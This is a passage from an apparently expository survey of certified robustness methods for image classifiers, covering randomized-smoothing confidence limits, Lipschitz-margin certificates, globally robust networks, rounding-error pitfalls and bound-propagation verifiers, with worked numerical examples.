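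The two samples have to be separate because a class that comes first partly by luck also has an inflated count in that sample. A wrong guess in step 1 does little harm. If the guess is "dog" but "cat" is the most probable class, the true probability of "dog" is below one half. The procedure can then return a radius only if the lower limit for "dog" is too high, which happens with probability at most α.

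Cohen and colleagues give an empirical reason for step 4. In their experiments, the votes that didn't go to A typically went to a single runner-up rather than spreading evenly over the other classes, so $1-\underline{p_A}$ was "a reasonably tight upper bound" on the runner-up's probability. The bound is loose for the cat picture, because dog got less than a third of the votes that cat didn't get. The upper bound on dog's probability is 49.55%, while the estimate from the count is 15%, and the resulting radius is 0.011σ.

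Later evidence suggests that votes are split among classes more often than a sample of 100 shows. Däubener, Krueger and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating uncertainty quantification into randomized smoothing based robustness guarantees*, labelled 1,000 noisy copies of each image instead of 100 and more often got several different labels for the same image. On ImageNet, about half of the images received more than one label. But a few votes for lower-ranked classes hardly affect the radius.

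### Setting limits for every class

The most direct way to keep the runner-up is to estimate all the classes at once. Delattre and colleagues describe this version:

1. Label $n$ noisy copies and count the votes for each of the $c$ classes.
2. Compute a Clopper–Pearson interval for every class, with a budget of $\alpha/c$ each.
3. Take the class with the highest lower limit as A.
4. Take the highest upper limit among the other classes as $\overline{p_B}$, and put both limits into the runner-up formula.

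All the intervals hold simultaneously with probability at least $1-\alpha$, so the runner-up does not have to be known in advance, and the same copies can be used to pick A.

With 1,000 classes, each end of each interval gets one two-thousandth of the allowed error probability. Cat's probability is then at least 49.5% and dog's at most 16.8%, which gives a radius of 0.475σ. The one-against-the-rest certificate would give no radius at this confidence level, because cat's lower limit is below one half.

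Liang (2025), in *Enhanced Estimation Techniques for Certified Radii in Randomized Smoothing*, tries to avoid the loss from using separate intervals for the top class and the runner-up. The limits of those intervals assume that the same sample greatly overrepresents the top class and greatly underrepresents the runner-up. Liang instead searches over all probabilities for the top class, the runner-up and everything else to find the smallest gap between the top two that is plausible given the counts.

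The idea is sound, but the reported gains should be treated with caution. On CIFAR-10, Liang compares this method with Clopper–Pearson limits under a Bonferroni correction. Certified accuracy rises from 77.4% to 78.0% at a radius of 0.5, the smallest in the table, and from 58.2% to 61.4% at 2.5. From 3.0 to 4.5, certified accuracy is zero with the older method but stays at exactly 53.8% with the new one. This plateau is suspicious because a valid method should reach zero soon after the older one does. Even a unanimous vote supports only a limited radius, and Clopper–Pearson limits with an undivided error budget are already the shortest possible without randomization.

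### Grouping the unlikely classes

Most of the 1,000 intervals in the previous procedure cover classes with almost no votes. Delattre and colleagues reduce the number of intervals by putting these classes into one group, which they call the *class partitioning method*:

1. Label $n_0$ noisy copies, 100 in their experiments. Call the most frequent class A and the second most frequent B, and put all the others into a group M.
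2. While M has more votes than B, take the largest class out of M and treat it separately.
3. Label $n$ fresh copies and count the votes for A, for B, for each class taken out in step 2, and for M as a whole.
4. Divide α by the number of these buckets, including A. Compute a lower limit for A and an upper limit for each of the others.
5. Put A's lower limit and the highest of the upper limits into the runner-up formula.

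Suppose the first 100 copies of the cat picture split in the same proportions as the table: 52 for cat, 15 for dog, 12 for fox, 9 for wolf and 12 for the rest. The group M starts with 33 votes, more than dog's 15. Removing fox leaves 21, and then removing wolf leaves 12, so the procedure stops. The five buckets are cat, dog, fox, wolf and the remaining 996 classes, and each gets a budget of 0.0002. Cat's probability is at least 50.2% and dog's is at most 16.3%, so the radius is 0.494σ.

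An upper limit on the merged group's probability is also an upper limit for each of the 996 classes in it. As long as the group has fewer votes than dog, its limit is below dog's and doesn't affect the radius. A group formed from the first sample of 100 can turn out to have more votes than dog in the second sample. The radius then shrinks but stays valid, because the procedure fixes the groups before it draws the copies it uses for estimation.

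### Naming the runner-up first

Däubener and colleagues test whether the first sample identifies the runner-up clearly enough to name it. They use a method by the statisticians Hung and Fithian, which compares two neighbouring classes in the ranking as if each of their votes were a coin toss:

1. Label 1,000 noisy copies and sort the classes by their counts.
2. Test whether the first class beats the second. If the *p*-value, the probability of a split at least this uneven from a fair coin, is above α, return no radius.
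3. Test in the same way whether the second class beats the third. If it does, name it as the runner-up B.
4. Label a fresh sample, usually 100,000 copies. If step 3 named a runner-up, compute a lower limit for A and an upper limit for B, with a budget of $\alpha/2$ each.
5. If step 3 named no runner-up, or if the two limits add up to more than 1, use the one-against-the-rest certificate with the whole budget.

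For the cat picture, this procedure can miss most of the available radius. If the first 1,000 copies split in the usual proportions, dog has 150 votes and fox has 120. A fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time, and the test allows only 0.1%. The procedure therefore falls back on the one-against-the-rest certificate, which gives a radius of 0.011σ for the 10,000 votes in the table. With dog at 150 votes, the test would name it the runner-up only if fox had 97 or fewer, and the radius would then be 0.497σ.

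The test fails when two rival classes have nearly equal probabilities, but then it hardly matters which of them is the runner-up. If dog and fox both have a probability of about 15%, either one gives nearly the same radius. The fallback is harmless only when A has nearly all the votes or a single rival has nearly all the rest.

Däubener and colleagues also understate the total error, because they don't add the probability that the first sample names a wrong class. They prove that this probability is at most α, and that the limits computed from the second sample are valid with probability at least $1-\alpha$. But the second proof covers only the probability of the class that the test named. If the test named fox and dog was the true runner-up, a correct upper limit for fox could still be too low for dog.

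Step 5 adds a smaller source of error because the procedure decides whether to use the whole error budget for cat's lower limit only after it has seen the second sample's counts. Cat's limit can then fail with probability $\alpha$ and dog's with probability $\alpha/2$, for a total of $1.5\alpha$ instead of $\alpha$. With the naming error, the strict upper bound is $2.5\alpha$, or 0.25% instead of 0.1%. The real error is probably much smaller than this worst-case sum, but guaranteeing the stated 99.9% would require setting $\alpha$ to 0.0004.

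### Whether two limits are enough

Voráček proposes a simpler solution, which gives half the budget ($\alpha/2$) to A and half to the rival with the most votes in the second sample, which may not be the true runner-up. Delattre and colleagues call the use of $\alpha/2$ "erroneous" and say the budget must be divided among all $c$ classes.

Voráček's argument is short. Fix A beforehand, let B be the true runner-up, and let $N_j$ be the number of votes for class $j$. The upper limit $U(k)$ grows with the count $k$, and the most-counted rival has at least as many votes as B. Therefore

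$$U\Big(\max_{j \neq A} N_j\Big) \ge U(N_B)$$

B is a fixed class, even though we don't know which, so $U(N_B)$ falls below $p_B$ with probability at most $\alpha/2$. The limit for the most-counted rival is at least as high as $U(N_B)$, so it falls below $p_B$ no more often. No rival is more probable than B, so a limit that is at least $p_B$ holds for every rival. Adding the $\alpha/2$ for cat gives a total error probability of at most $\alpha$, however many classes there are.

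The counterexample from Delattre and colleagues concerns a different event, in which the intervals for all classes hold at once. They calculate the probability of this event for a simple distribution over several classes. Without a full correction, it can fall below $1-\alpha$.

The certificate can be valid even if some of the intervals are wrong. Suppose that cat has a probability of 50% and ten rivals have 5% each. If each rival's upper limit is allowed a 0.05% chance of being too low, the chance that at least one of the ten is too low can approach 0.5%, five times the total error budget of 0.1%. But the certificate uses only the highest of the ten limits, which is too low only if all ten are.

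The proof requires fixing A on a separate sample. With ten classes at a probability of 10% each, the lower limit for any particular class is too high in about 0.05% of runs. If we choose A as the class with the most votes and compute its limit from the same votes, the limit is too high whenever any of the ten would be, which is close to 0.5% of runs. A false certificate is less likely than that, since A's lower limit would also have to exceed the second class's upper limit. But the short proof no longer applies, whereas intervals for every class at $\alpha/c$ remain valid.

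The objection therefore applies to someone who picks A from the estimation sample or wants every interval to hold, but not to a procedure that fixes A first, as Cohen and colleagues' does. Class partitioning also fixes A first, so it could use $\alpha/2$ as well.

The proof still works if the first sample picks the wrong class as A. Suppose it picks dog when cat is more probable. If both limits hold, dog's lower limit is at most dog's probability, and the upper limit for the most-counted rival is at least cat's probability. Dog's lower limit is therefore below the rival's upper limit, so the procedure returns no radius.

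The table compares the procedures on two sets of 10,000 votes, the split vote from the start of the section and a unanimous vote for cat:

| Procedure | Budget per limit | Split vote | Unanimous vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-against-the-rest | α | 0.011σ | 3.20σ |
| Intervals for all 1,000 classes | α/2,000 per end | 0.475σ | 2.98σ |
| Class partitioning | α/5 for the split vote, α/3 for the unanimous one | 0.494σ | 3.16σ |
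| Naming test | α/2 if it names dog, otherwise α | 0.497σ if it names dog, otherwise 0.011σ | 3.20σ |
| Most-counted rival | α/2 | 0.497σ | 3.17σ |

For the split vote, the disputed correction changes the certified radius by at most 0.022σ, while merging the rival classes reduces it by nearly 0.49σ. For the unanimous vote, the one-against-the-rest certificate is best because there is no runner-up worth estimating and none of the allowed error probability goes to a second confidence limit.

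### Results on real networks

Experiments show the same pattern, and the noise level has the deciding effect. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 1 and α = 0.001, Voráček found an average radius of 0.50 with the one-against-the-rest certificate and 0.61 with the runner-up certificate, a gain of 22%. How the budget was split between the two limits had no significant effect.

This setting favours the runner-up certificate. Noise with σ = 1 makes a 32-by-32-pixel image almost unrecognisable, and Cohen and colleagues' smoothed classifier classified only 47% of CIFAR-10 images correctly at that level. For many images, the predicted class then gets less than half of the votes, which is too few for the one-against-the-rest certificate.

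Däubener and colleagues found only minor gains in certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. The low noise levels of their networks, 0.25 and 0.3, could explain this, because fewer images have a split vote at those levels. Another possible explanation is that their test identified a runner-up in only about 30% of cases, even after they raised the first sample from 100 copies to 1,000 to help find one. In the other cases they used the one-against-the-rest certificate. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, so it is weak evidence against estimating the runner-up by other means.

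Delattre and colleagues made the broadest comparison. They tested the one-against-the-rest certificate, intervals for all classes, and class partitioning on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images at four noise levels from 0.12 to 1, and on 500 ImageNet images at three levels from 0.25 to 1. They used 100 noisy copies of each image for the first sample and 10,000 for the second, with α = 0.001.

- At high noise, intervals for all classes beat the one-against-the-rest certificate, and class partitioning did about as well as they did.
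- At low noise, the one-against-the-rest certificate was better, and class partitioning came close to it.
- In between, class partitioning was the best of the three.

On ImageNet, class partitioning typically needed only three to five buckets instead of 1,000 classes. The gains were slightly larger than on CIFAR-10, where dividing the budget by ten has little effect. Delattre and colleagues left the most-counted rival with $\alpha/2$ out of the comparison because they consider it invalid. The calculations above suggest it would have done at least as well as class partitioning.

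### Stopping early

The number of noisy copies determines most of the computing time. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet image with 100,000 copies on a single graphics card. Far fewer copies are often enough, because people usually want to know whether an image is robust at one particular radius, and clear cases can be decided quickly.

A Clopper–Pearson limit isn't valid if it is recomputed after every batch and sampling stops when the result looks good, because each computation is another chance to be wrong. Voráček uses *confidence sequences*, which are limits that hold simultaneously at every sample size. One version recomputes the limits only when the sample has doubled, and allots an error probability of $\alpha/(k(k+1))$ to the $k$-th computation. These probabilities add up to $\alpha$ even if the sampling never ends.

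Another version tests all possible probabilities at once by treating each as the odds in a betting game. If cat's true probability were 50%, nobody could expect to make money by betting on the next label at fair odds for 50%. If a betting strategy multiplies its stake by 1,000 at those odds, that is strong evidence against 50%, and the method rules that value out.

On CIFAR-10, the betting version needed an average of 531 copies to decide whether an image was robust at a radius of 0.5, and 2,130 at a radius of 2. An earlier method, which tries up to four fixed sample sizes in turn, needed 1,976 and 4,623. Voráček ran these tests with the one-against-the-rest certificate, but the betting method also works for the runner-up, using one sequence for A and one for the most-counted rival, each with half the budget.

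### Choosing a procedure

The first sample is a good guide to which certificate to use, because it is independent of the second and looking at it uses none of the budget. If nearly all of its votes go to A, or to A and a single rival, the one-against-the-rest certificate is the best choice because it is the simplest and leaves the whole budget for A. The votes are usually distributed this way at low noise, and always are with two classes.

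Estimating the runner-up's probability is worthwhile if the first sample is split among three or more classes or A has less than about half of the votes. Computing an upper limit at $\alpha/2$ for the rival with the most votes is then the easiest valid method, and it gives the largest radius of the methods in the table. If the two limits add up to more than 1, the user can replace the rival's limit with $1-\underline{p_A}$, provided that $\underline{p_A}$ is still computed at $\alpha/2$. This avoids the flaw in Däubener and colleagues' procedure.

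Class partitioning is a reasonable alternative for anyone who wants separate limits on the main rivals' probabilities that all hold at once. It loses very little radius, even with 1,000 classes. Intervals for every class lose more radius, but they are worth using when there is only one sample, so A and the limits have to come from the same votes, or when someone needs the whole list of probabilities. With ten classes the extra loss is small.

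Computing a certificate doesn't require knowing which class is the runner-up, so testing for the runner-up's identity gives no larger radius than using the rival class with the highest sample count. The test is useful when the identity matters, for instance to someone who wants to aim a targeted attack at the runner-up and needs to know that the ranking isn't due to sampling chance.

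## When a lower-ranked class is closer than the runner-up

Smoothing a classifier with random noise puts the same limit on how fast any other class's score can grow as the input changes, so the runner-up is always the class to guard against. Most classifiers have no such common limit. If cat ranks first, dog second and fox third, a smaller change to the input can be enough to put fox ahead of cat than to put dog ahead.

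How close a rival is depends on its margin and on the margin's *slope*, the greatest rate at which a perturbation can shrink the margin. A certificate that uses only the runner-up's margin can still be sound, but it must divide that margin by a slope at least as large as every rival's.

### The distance to each rival

We can calculate the distances exactly when the scores are linear, meaning that each class has a weight vector $w_j$ and a constant $b_j$:

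$$z_j(x) = w_j^T x + b_j$$

A perturbation $\delta$ changes the margin over rival $j$ to

$$m_j(x+\delta) = m_j(x) + (w_A - w_j)^T\delta$$

For a perturbation of a given length, the last term is most negative when $\delta$ points directly against $w_A - w_j$. The margin then falls by $\|w_A - w_j\|$ per unit of distance, which is its slope. The rival draws level at a distance of

$$r_j(x) = \frac{z_A(x) - z_j(x)}{\|w_A - w_j\|}$$

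and the true distance is the smallest of these values over all rivals.

Take a classifier of points in the plane, with three classes, and a point at the origin:

| Class | Score | Weights | Margin | Slope | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | (0, 0) | – | – | – |
| B | 2 | (0.5, 0) | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| C | 1 | (0, 4) | 2 | 4 | 0.5 |

If we move the point by 0.5 along the second axis, C's score rises from 1 to 3 and equals A's, while B's stays at 2. To make B's score equal A's, we would have to move the point by 2 along the first axis. C starts twice as far behind A as B does but can gain eight times as fast. In general, a lower-ranked class is closer than the runner-up whenever the ratio of its slope to the runner-up's is larger than the ratio of its margin to the runner-up's.

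The closest class can also depend on the norm. If we measure perturbations in the $L_\infty$ norm, the slope is the sum of the absolute values of the entries in $w_A - w_j$ instead of the vector's Euclidean length. Suppose that B trails by 1 with a weight difference of (1, 1), and C trails by 1.05 with a weight difference of (0, 1.6). C is closer in Euclidean distance (0.66 against 0.71), but B is closer in the $L_\infty$ norm (0.50 against 0.66).

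### How DeepFool chooses a class

The scores of a neural network aren't linear, but close to any given image a linear function approximates them well. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, built an untargeted attack on this idea:

1. Compute every class's score at the current image, and the gradient of each score, which serves as its weight vector.
2. Use the linear formula to estimate the distance to each rival, and pick the rival with the smallest estimate.
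3. Move the image by that distance, straight towards the estimated boundary.
4. If the label hasn't changed, go back to step 1 with the new image.

At the end, DeepFool lengthens the total perturbation by 2% to push the image just past the boundary. In the three-class example, it needs only one pass, targeting C and returning a perturbation of length 0.51. An attack aimed at the runner-up would need a perturbation longer than 2.

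Because DeepFool recalculates the distances after each step, it can switch its target to another class along the way. It is greedy, so it isn't guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation, but the perturbations it finds are short. On GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, they averaged 0.19% of the length of the image, compared with 4.7% for the one-step fast gradient sign method.

The runner-up is often the closest class. Tursynbek, Petiushko and Oseledets (2020), in *Geometry-Inspired Top-k Adversarial Perturbations*, remark that DeepFool usually just swaps the top two classes. The runner-up is therefore a reasonable first guess for an attacker, but a proof also has to hold for the images where another class is closer.

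### A sound and an unsound use of the runner-up

Suppose we know only the runner-up's margin, which is 1 in the example, and want to compute a radius from it. We could divide the margin by either of two obvious quantities.

Dividing by the runner-up's own slope gives 1/0.5 = 2. This is the correct distance to B, but it is not a valid certified radius, because a perturbation of just over 0.5 changes the label to C.

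Dividing by the steepest slope of any rival gives 1/4 = 0.25. This is sound for any classifier. Write $L_j$ for the slope of the margin over rival $j$ and $L$ for a limit that none of the slopes exceeds. Every rival trails by at least the runner-up's margin $m_B$, so

$$\frac{m_j}{L_j} \;\ge\; \frac{m_j}{L} \;\ge\; \frac{m_B}{L}$$

The resulting radius is only half the true distance of 0.5, because the calculation combines B's small margin with C's steep slope, as if a single class had both.

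The radius can be much less than half the true distance. If C's score were −7 instead of 1, C would be 2.5 away and B would be the closest class, at 2. But the shared slope would still be 4 and the radius still 0.25, an eighth of the true distance. With 999 rival classes, the steepest slope may well belong to one whose score is far below the top score.

### Lipschitz constants and the square root of two

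For a network, we need a limit on the slopes that holds everywhere the adversary might go, not just at the original image. A function $F$ has a *Lipschitz constant* $L$ if

$$\|F(x) - F(x')\| \le L\,\|x - x'\|$$

for every pair of inputs. The constant is *global* if this holds for all possible inputs and *local* if it holds only within some region, such as a ball around one image.

Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, treat the network as a function that turns an image into a whole list of scores, with one Lipschitz constant $L$ for the list. They prove that no perturbation shorter than

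$$R = \frac{m_B(x)}{\sqrt{2}\,L}$$

can change the prediction.

The factor of $\sqrt{2}$ appears because a perturbation can change two scores at once. A perturbation of length $r$ can move the list of scores by a Euclidean distance of at most $Lr$. Within this limit, the margin shrinks most when the predicted class's score falls by $Lr/\sqrt{2}$ and the rival's rises by the same amount. The squares of these changes add up to $(Lr)^2$, and the margin shrinks by $\sqrt{2}\,Lr$, compared with $Lr$ if only the predicted class's score changes. This holds for every rival, so the one with the smallest margin determines the radius.

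The factor changes with the norm. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks of this kind, gives a general version in which the same norm measures the input and the scores. The factor is 2 in the $L_\infty$ norm, where every score can move by the full $Lr$, and 1 in the $L_1$ norm, where the changes in all the scores add up to at most $Lr$.

In the three-class example, the Lipschitz constant of the list of scores is 4, and this certificate gives a radius of 0.18. It is smaller than 0.25 because the formula allows for a fall in A's score, which is in fact constant. The four calculations compare as follows:

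| Margin | Divided by | Radius | Sound? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runner-up's | its own slope | 2.00 | no |
| Each rival's, keeping the smallest result | its own slope | 0.50 | yes, and exact |
| Runner-up's | steepest slope of any rival | 0.25 | yes |
| Runner-up's | √2 times the constant for all scores | 0.18 | yes |

Delattre and colleagues point out that computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard. The usual substitute is to find an upper bound on each layer's Lipschitz constant and multiply the bounds together. For a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix, the bound is the matrix's *spectral norm*, the largest factor by which it can stretch any vector. For ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, the bound is 1.

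The product is exact only if every layer in turn stretches the perturbation as much as it can, which rarely happens. In a small image classifier with ordinary training, Tsuzuku and colleagues found that the product was about 40 times the steepest slope they could find by searching. The median certified radius was 0.012, while DeepFool needed a median perturbation of 0.97 to change the predicted class.

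They then trained the same network to have large margins relative to its Lipschitz constant. The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants was then only 1.42 times the steepest slope they found, and the median certified radius rose to 1.02. The proof therefore covered perturbations large enough to change the original network's prediction on most images. In the ordinary network, the layer product had loosened the bound far more than the factor of $\sqrt{2}$ had.

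### Slopes from the last layer

Tsuzuku and colleagues also have a version that gives each rival its own slope, and this is the one they used in their experiments. Most networks end in a linear layer. Everything before it turns the image into a list of features $h(x)$, and the last layer computes $z_j = w_j^T h(x) + b_j$. If the features have a Lipschitz constant $L_h$, a perturbation of length $r$ moves them by at most $L_h r$. The linear formula then applies to the features, and the certified radius is

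$$R = \min_{j \neq A} \frac{m_j(x)}{L_h\,\|w_A - w_j\|}$$

The constant $L_h$ in the formula is the same for all rivals, so their slopes differ only because of the last layer's weights. A class with an unusually long weight vector has a steep slope.

*Normalising* the last layer means scaling every weight vector to length 1. The distance between two such vectors then depends only on the angle between them. It is 1 at 60 degrees, 1.41 at 90 degrees and 1.73 at 120 degrees, and is never more than 2. If all the angles lie between 60 and 120 degrees, the steepest slope is at most 1.73 times the gentlest, so a class can replace the runner-up in the formula only if its margin is less than 1.73 times the runner-up's. In the three-class example, one slope was eight times the other, so C could have trailed by almost 8 points and still been closer than B.

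So normalising makes the slopes more even but not necessarily equal. They are equal if the weight vectors are all equally far apart. For instance, if the vectors are all at right angles to one another, every slope is $\sqrt{2}\,L_h$. When the slopes are equal, the runner-up always gives the smallest radius in the formula. In the network itself, fox may still overtake cat before dog does, because the features may move more easily in fox's direction. The certificate would still be sound, because the proof uses the same bound on movement in every direction.

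Normalisation has to be part of training. Rescaling the weights of a finished network would change its scores and possibly its answers.

### Local slopes

A global constant has to cover the steepest change in scores anywhere in the space of images, even far from the image in question. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, consider this a basic flaw. They argue that an ideal robust classifier has nearly constant scores over large regions and sharp transitions between them, so its global constant would reflect only the transitions.

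Their certificate uses a separate local slope for each rival. For Euclidean perturbations it is

$$R = \max_{\rho>0}\;\min\left\{\min_{j \neq A} \frac{m_j(x)}{\max_{\|y-x\|\le \rho}\|\nabla z_A(y) - \nabla z_j(y)\|},\; \rho\right\}$$

The symbol $\nabla$ stands for the gradient, so the denominator is the steepest slope of the margin over $j$ within a distance $\rho$ of the image. The proof adds up the changes in the margin along the straight line from the image to the perturbed image. The radius can't exceed $\rho$, because nothing limits the slopes further out.

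Choosing $\rho$ is a compromise. Suppose there is only one rival, with a margin of 2, and the steepest slope is 2 within a distance of 0.5, 2.5 within a distance of 1, and 8 within a distance of 2:

- With $\rho = 0.5$, dividing the margin by the slope gives 1, but the radius can be only 0.5.
- With $\rho = 1$, the radius is 0.8.
- With $\rho = 2$, the ball contains a steep region and the radius drops to 0.25.

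For linear scores the slopes are the same everywhere, and the certificate gives the exact distance.

Hein and Andriushchenko use a slope for each pair of classes, which helps even when the slopes are not local. Some earlier work had proposed limiting the slope of each score separately. The slope of a margin is never more than the sum of the two scores' slopes, but it can be much less, because scores that rise together leave the margin unchanged. If we add the vector (0, 10) to all three weight vectors in the example, the margins and true distances stay the same everywhere, but the individual slopes become 10 for A, about 10 for B and 14 for C. Dividing each margin by the sum of the two slopes now gives a radius of 0.05 instead of 0.5, and this radius is wrongly set by B rather than C.

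In Hein and Andriushchenko's experiments, the local slopes were up to eight times smaller than the global ones. But the local slopes were hard to compute. Hein and Andriushchenko computed them for kernel methods, which classify an input by its similarity to training examples, and for networks with one hidden layer. They say the computation required grows rapidly with more layers.

### Globally robust networks

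Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, went back to global constants and built the certificate into the network. They add one more output to the list of classes, which means "not certified". For a required radius $\varepsilon$, its score is

$$z_\bot(x) = \max_{j \neq A}\big(z_j(x) + \varepsilon K_{Aj}\big)$$

where $K_{Aj}$ is an upper limit on the slope of the margin over rival $j$. Each term is the highest score that the rival could reach, relative to the predicted class, within a distance $\varepsilon$. If A still has the highest score, no rival can catch up and the prediction is certified. Otherwise the network declines to answer.

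In the three-class example, the rival that sets this score depends on the radius:

| Required radius | B's term | C's term | A's score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 1.8 | 3 | certified |
| 0.4 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 3 | certified |
| 0.6 | 2.3 | 3.4 | 3 | not certified |

For small radii, the runner-up, B, is the strongest rival because the scores can change very little. From a radius of about 0.29, C is the strongest rival. A certificate that checked only B would include every radius below 2.

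Training needs little change. "Not certified" is never the correct label, so ordinary training penalizes a high score for that output, and the network learns larger margins and smaller slopes.

Tsuzuku and colleagues' training method adds the same amount, $\sqrt{2}\,\varepsilon L$, to the score of every wrong class. At a radius of 0.4 in the example, this would raise B's score from 2 to 4.26, well above A's, although B's boundary is five times further away than the radius requires. Leino and colleagues avoid penalising a network for boundaries that are already distant.

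Leino and colleagues also reply to the objection against global constants. They prove that if local constants are enough to certify some classifier on a finite set of points, then another classifier gives those points the same labels and can be certified on all of them with a single global constant. This is possible because points with different labels must be more than $2\varepsilon$ apart if all of them are robust at radius $\varepsilon$, which leaves room for the scores to change at a steady rate between them. The proof doesn't show that training will find such a classifier.

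The experiments suggest that training only partly closes the gap between global and local limits. On CIFAR-10, the network's global limit was 15.8. A search found slopes of 11.0 somewhere in the space of images, so the limit was not very loose. But the average slope it found near the test images was only 3.7, so using local slopes could in principle still have tightened the bounds a lot. Still, the network certified 58.4% of the images at a radius of 36/255, or about 0.14, compared with 51.3% for the best earlier deterministic method, which used local constants.

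Randomized smoothing did better on the same test, at 64.2%, but its guarantee is only probabilistic. It also took over ten hours to certify the 10,000 test images, while the globally robust network took 0.4 seconds.

Classifying an image already produces all the scores. The slopes are the same for every image, so we can calculate them once after training. Checking 1,000 classes then takes 999 divisions, which is fast enough to remove the main practical reason for looking only at the runner-up.

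### What recent networks use

Publications from 2025 and 2026 use both forms of the certificate. Brau and colleagues present the runner-up's margin with a shared constant as the standard result, and the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) also starts from the runner-up's margin. The segmentation networks of Massena and colleagues also use the top two scores.

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) compares the predicted class with each of the other $N-1$ classes and defines the radius as the smallest that these comparisons give. This definition is sound whether or not the slopes are equal. When they are equal, it gives the same radius as the runner-up's margin alone.

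Hu and colleagues call their comparisons "one-vs-rest", and the 2026 review calls the runner-up's margin "one-versus-rest". These terms can mislead because both works keep the rival classes separate, unlike the one-against-the-rest certificate for randomized smoothing, which merges them into one class.

LipNeXt consists mostly of orthogonal matrices, which preserve the length of every vector. A perturbation therefore neither grows nor shrinks as it passes through such a layer, and multiplying the layer limits loses little. Hu and colleagues compare it with BRONet, a network from 2025. The table adds Leino and colleagues' results from 2021. Each entry gives the accuracy on unaltered images, followed by the certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255:

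| Network | CIFAR-10 | Tiny-ImageNet | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Globally robust network (2021) | 77.0% / 58.4% | 35.5% / 22.4% | – |
| BRONet (2025) | 81.6% / 70.6% | 41.2% / 29.0% | 49.3% / 37.6% |
| LipNeXt (2026) | 85.0% / 73.2% | 45.5% / 35.0% | 57.0% / 41.2% |

All of these networks were trained only on the original training images. LipNeXt reached 92.7% and 81.7% on CIFAR-10 when it was also trained on images from a generative model.

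These gains came from better architectures and larger networks, so they are weak evidence about which form of margin is better. The ImageNet version of LipNeXt has two billion parameters but is less accurate on unaltered images than GoogLeNet, which classified 68.7% of them correctly in the DeepFool experiments of 2015. A separately trained LipNeXt certified 22.4% of ImageNet images at a radius of 1.

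### Rounding errors

*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) shows that a certificate can be false even if it uses a separate slope for each rival class. The proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round, which can make the scores of two images differ by a fixed amount however close the images are. A network running on a real computer therefore has no Lipschitz constant.

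Rounding errors hardly matter for ordinary networks. Murray tested a certifier that has a formal proof of correctness for exact arithmetic, and found false certificates only at radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. But someone who controls the weights can make the errors much larger. Murray added a million to every value in the last hidden layer of a digit classifier and changed the output layer to subtract the effect. In exact arithmetic the two changes almost cancel, and neither affects the slopes. On a computer, the huge intermediate values cause large rounding errors.

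The altered network still classified 98.33% of the test images correctly, and the certifier approved 9,549 of the 10,000 images at a radius of 0.3. For 24 of those, Murray found another image within the radius that the network labelled differently. The same method refuted 7.9% of the certificates for a CIFAR-10 network. Murray proposes calculating how far rounding can move the scores anywhere within the radius, and requiring each rival's margin to exceed its slope times the radius by at least that much.

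## Checking each rival separately in network verifiers and voting ensembles

Network verifiers bound the predicted class's margin over each rival separately, so they don't have to assume which rival is closest. They compute these bounds from the network's weights, and the bounds, like local slopes, hold only in the neighbourhood of one image.

A similar calculation applies to ensembles, groups of models that vote on the answer. Here the adversary alters training labels instead of the image, and the distance to a rival is the number of labels the adversary must change to make that rival win.

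### How a verifier bounds a margin

For perturbations up to size $\varepsilon$, the verifier has to show that

$$\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} m_j(x+\delta) > 0 \qquad \text{for every } j \neq A$$

The exact minimum is hard to find because every ReLU puts a bend in the function. *Bound propagation* replaces the minimum with a lower bound that is easier to compute.

Take a network with two inputs, both 0, and an adversary who can change each by up to 1. It has two hidden neurons:

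$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$$

Cat's score is always 3, dog's is $0.5 + h_1 + h_2$ and fox's is $2h_1$. At the original input both neurons output 0, so cat leads dog by 2.5 and fox by 3.

The crudest method computes a range for each neuron. Both $x_1+x_2$ and $x_1-x_2$ lie between −2 and 2, so each neuron outputs at most 2. Dog can then gain at most 4, and cat's lead over dog is at least −1.5. This lower bound is too low because no input makes both neurons output 2 at once.

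CROWN, a method from 2018, uses straight lines instead of ranges. If a neuron's input $v$ lies between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$, then

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(v) \le \frac{u\,(v-l)}{u-l}$$

For both neurons this line is $v/2 + 1$. Adding the two lines gives $h_1 + h_2 \le x_1 + 2$, because the $x_2$ terms cancel. Cat's lead over dog is therefore at least $0.5 - x_1$, which is never below −0.5.

In a deeper network, CROWN works backwards from the margin to the input in this way, one layer at a time. Where the margin rises with a neuron's output, it needs a line below the ReLU, and any line $\alpha v$ with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 will do. Later versions tune $\alpha$ to get the highest limit. The result is a linear function $a^T x + b$ that never exceeds the margin. For a perturbation of $L_\infty$ size $\varepsilon$ around an image $x_0$, its minimum is

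$$a^T x_0 + b - \varepsilon \|a\|_1$$

where $\|a\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values in $a$.

A limit above zero proves that the rival can't overtake, but a limit below zero is inconclusive because the lines may be too loose. In the example, cat's actual smallest lead over dog is 0.5.

Verifiers resolve such cases by *branch and bound*, which splits the problem into smaller ones and bounds each separately. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, describe splitting the range of the inputs. For image classifiers, it is more common to split on a neuron. A neuron is off when its input is negative and on otherwise, and in either case the bend is gone:

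| Case | Lower limit on cat's lead over dog |
|---|---|
| No split | −0.5 |
| Neuron 1 off | 0.5 |
| Neuron 1 on | −0.5 |
| Neuron 1 on, neuron 2 off | 0.5 |
| Both neurons on | 0.5 |

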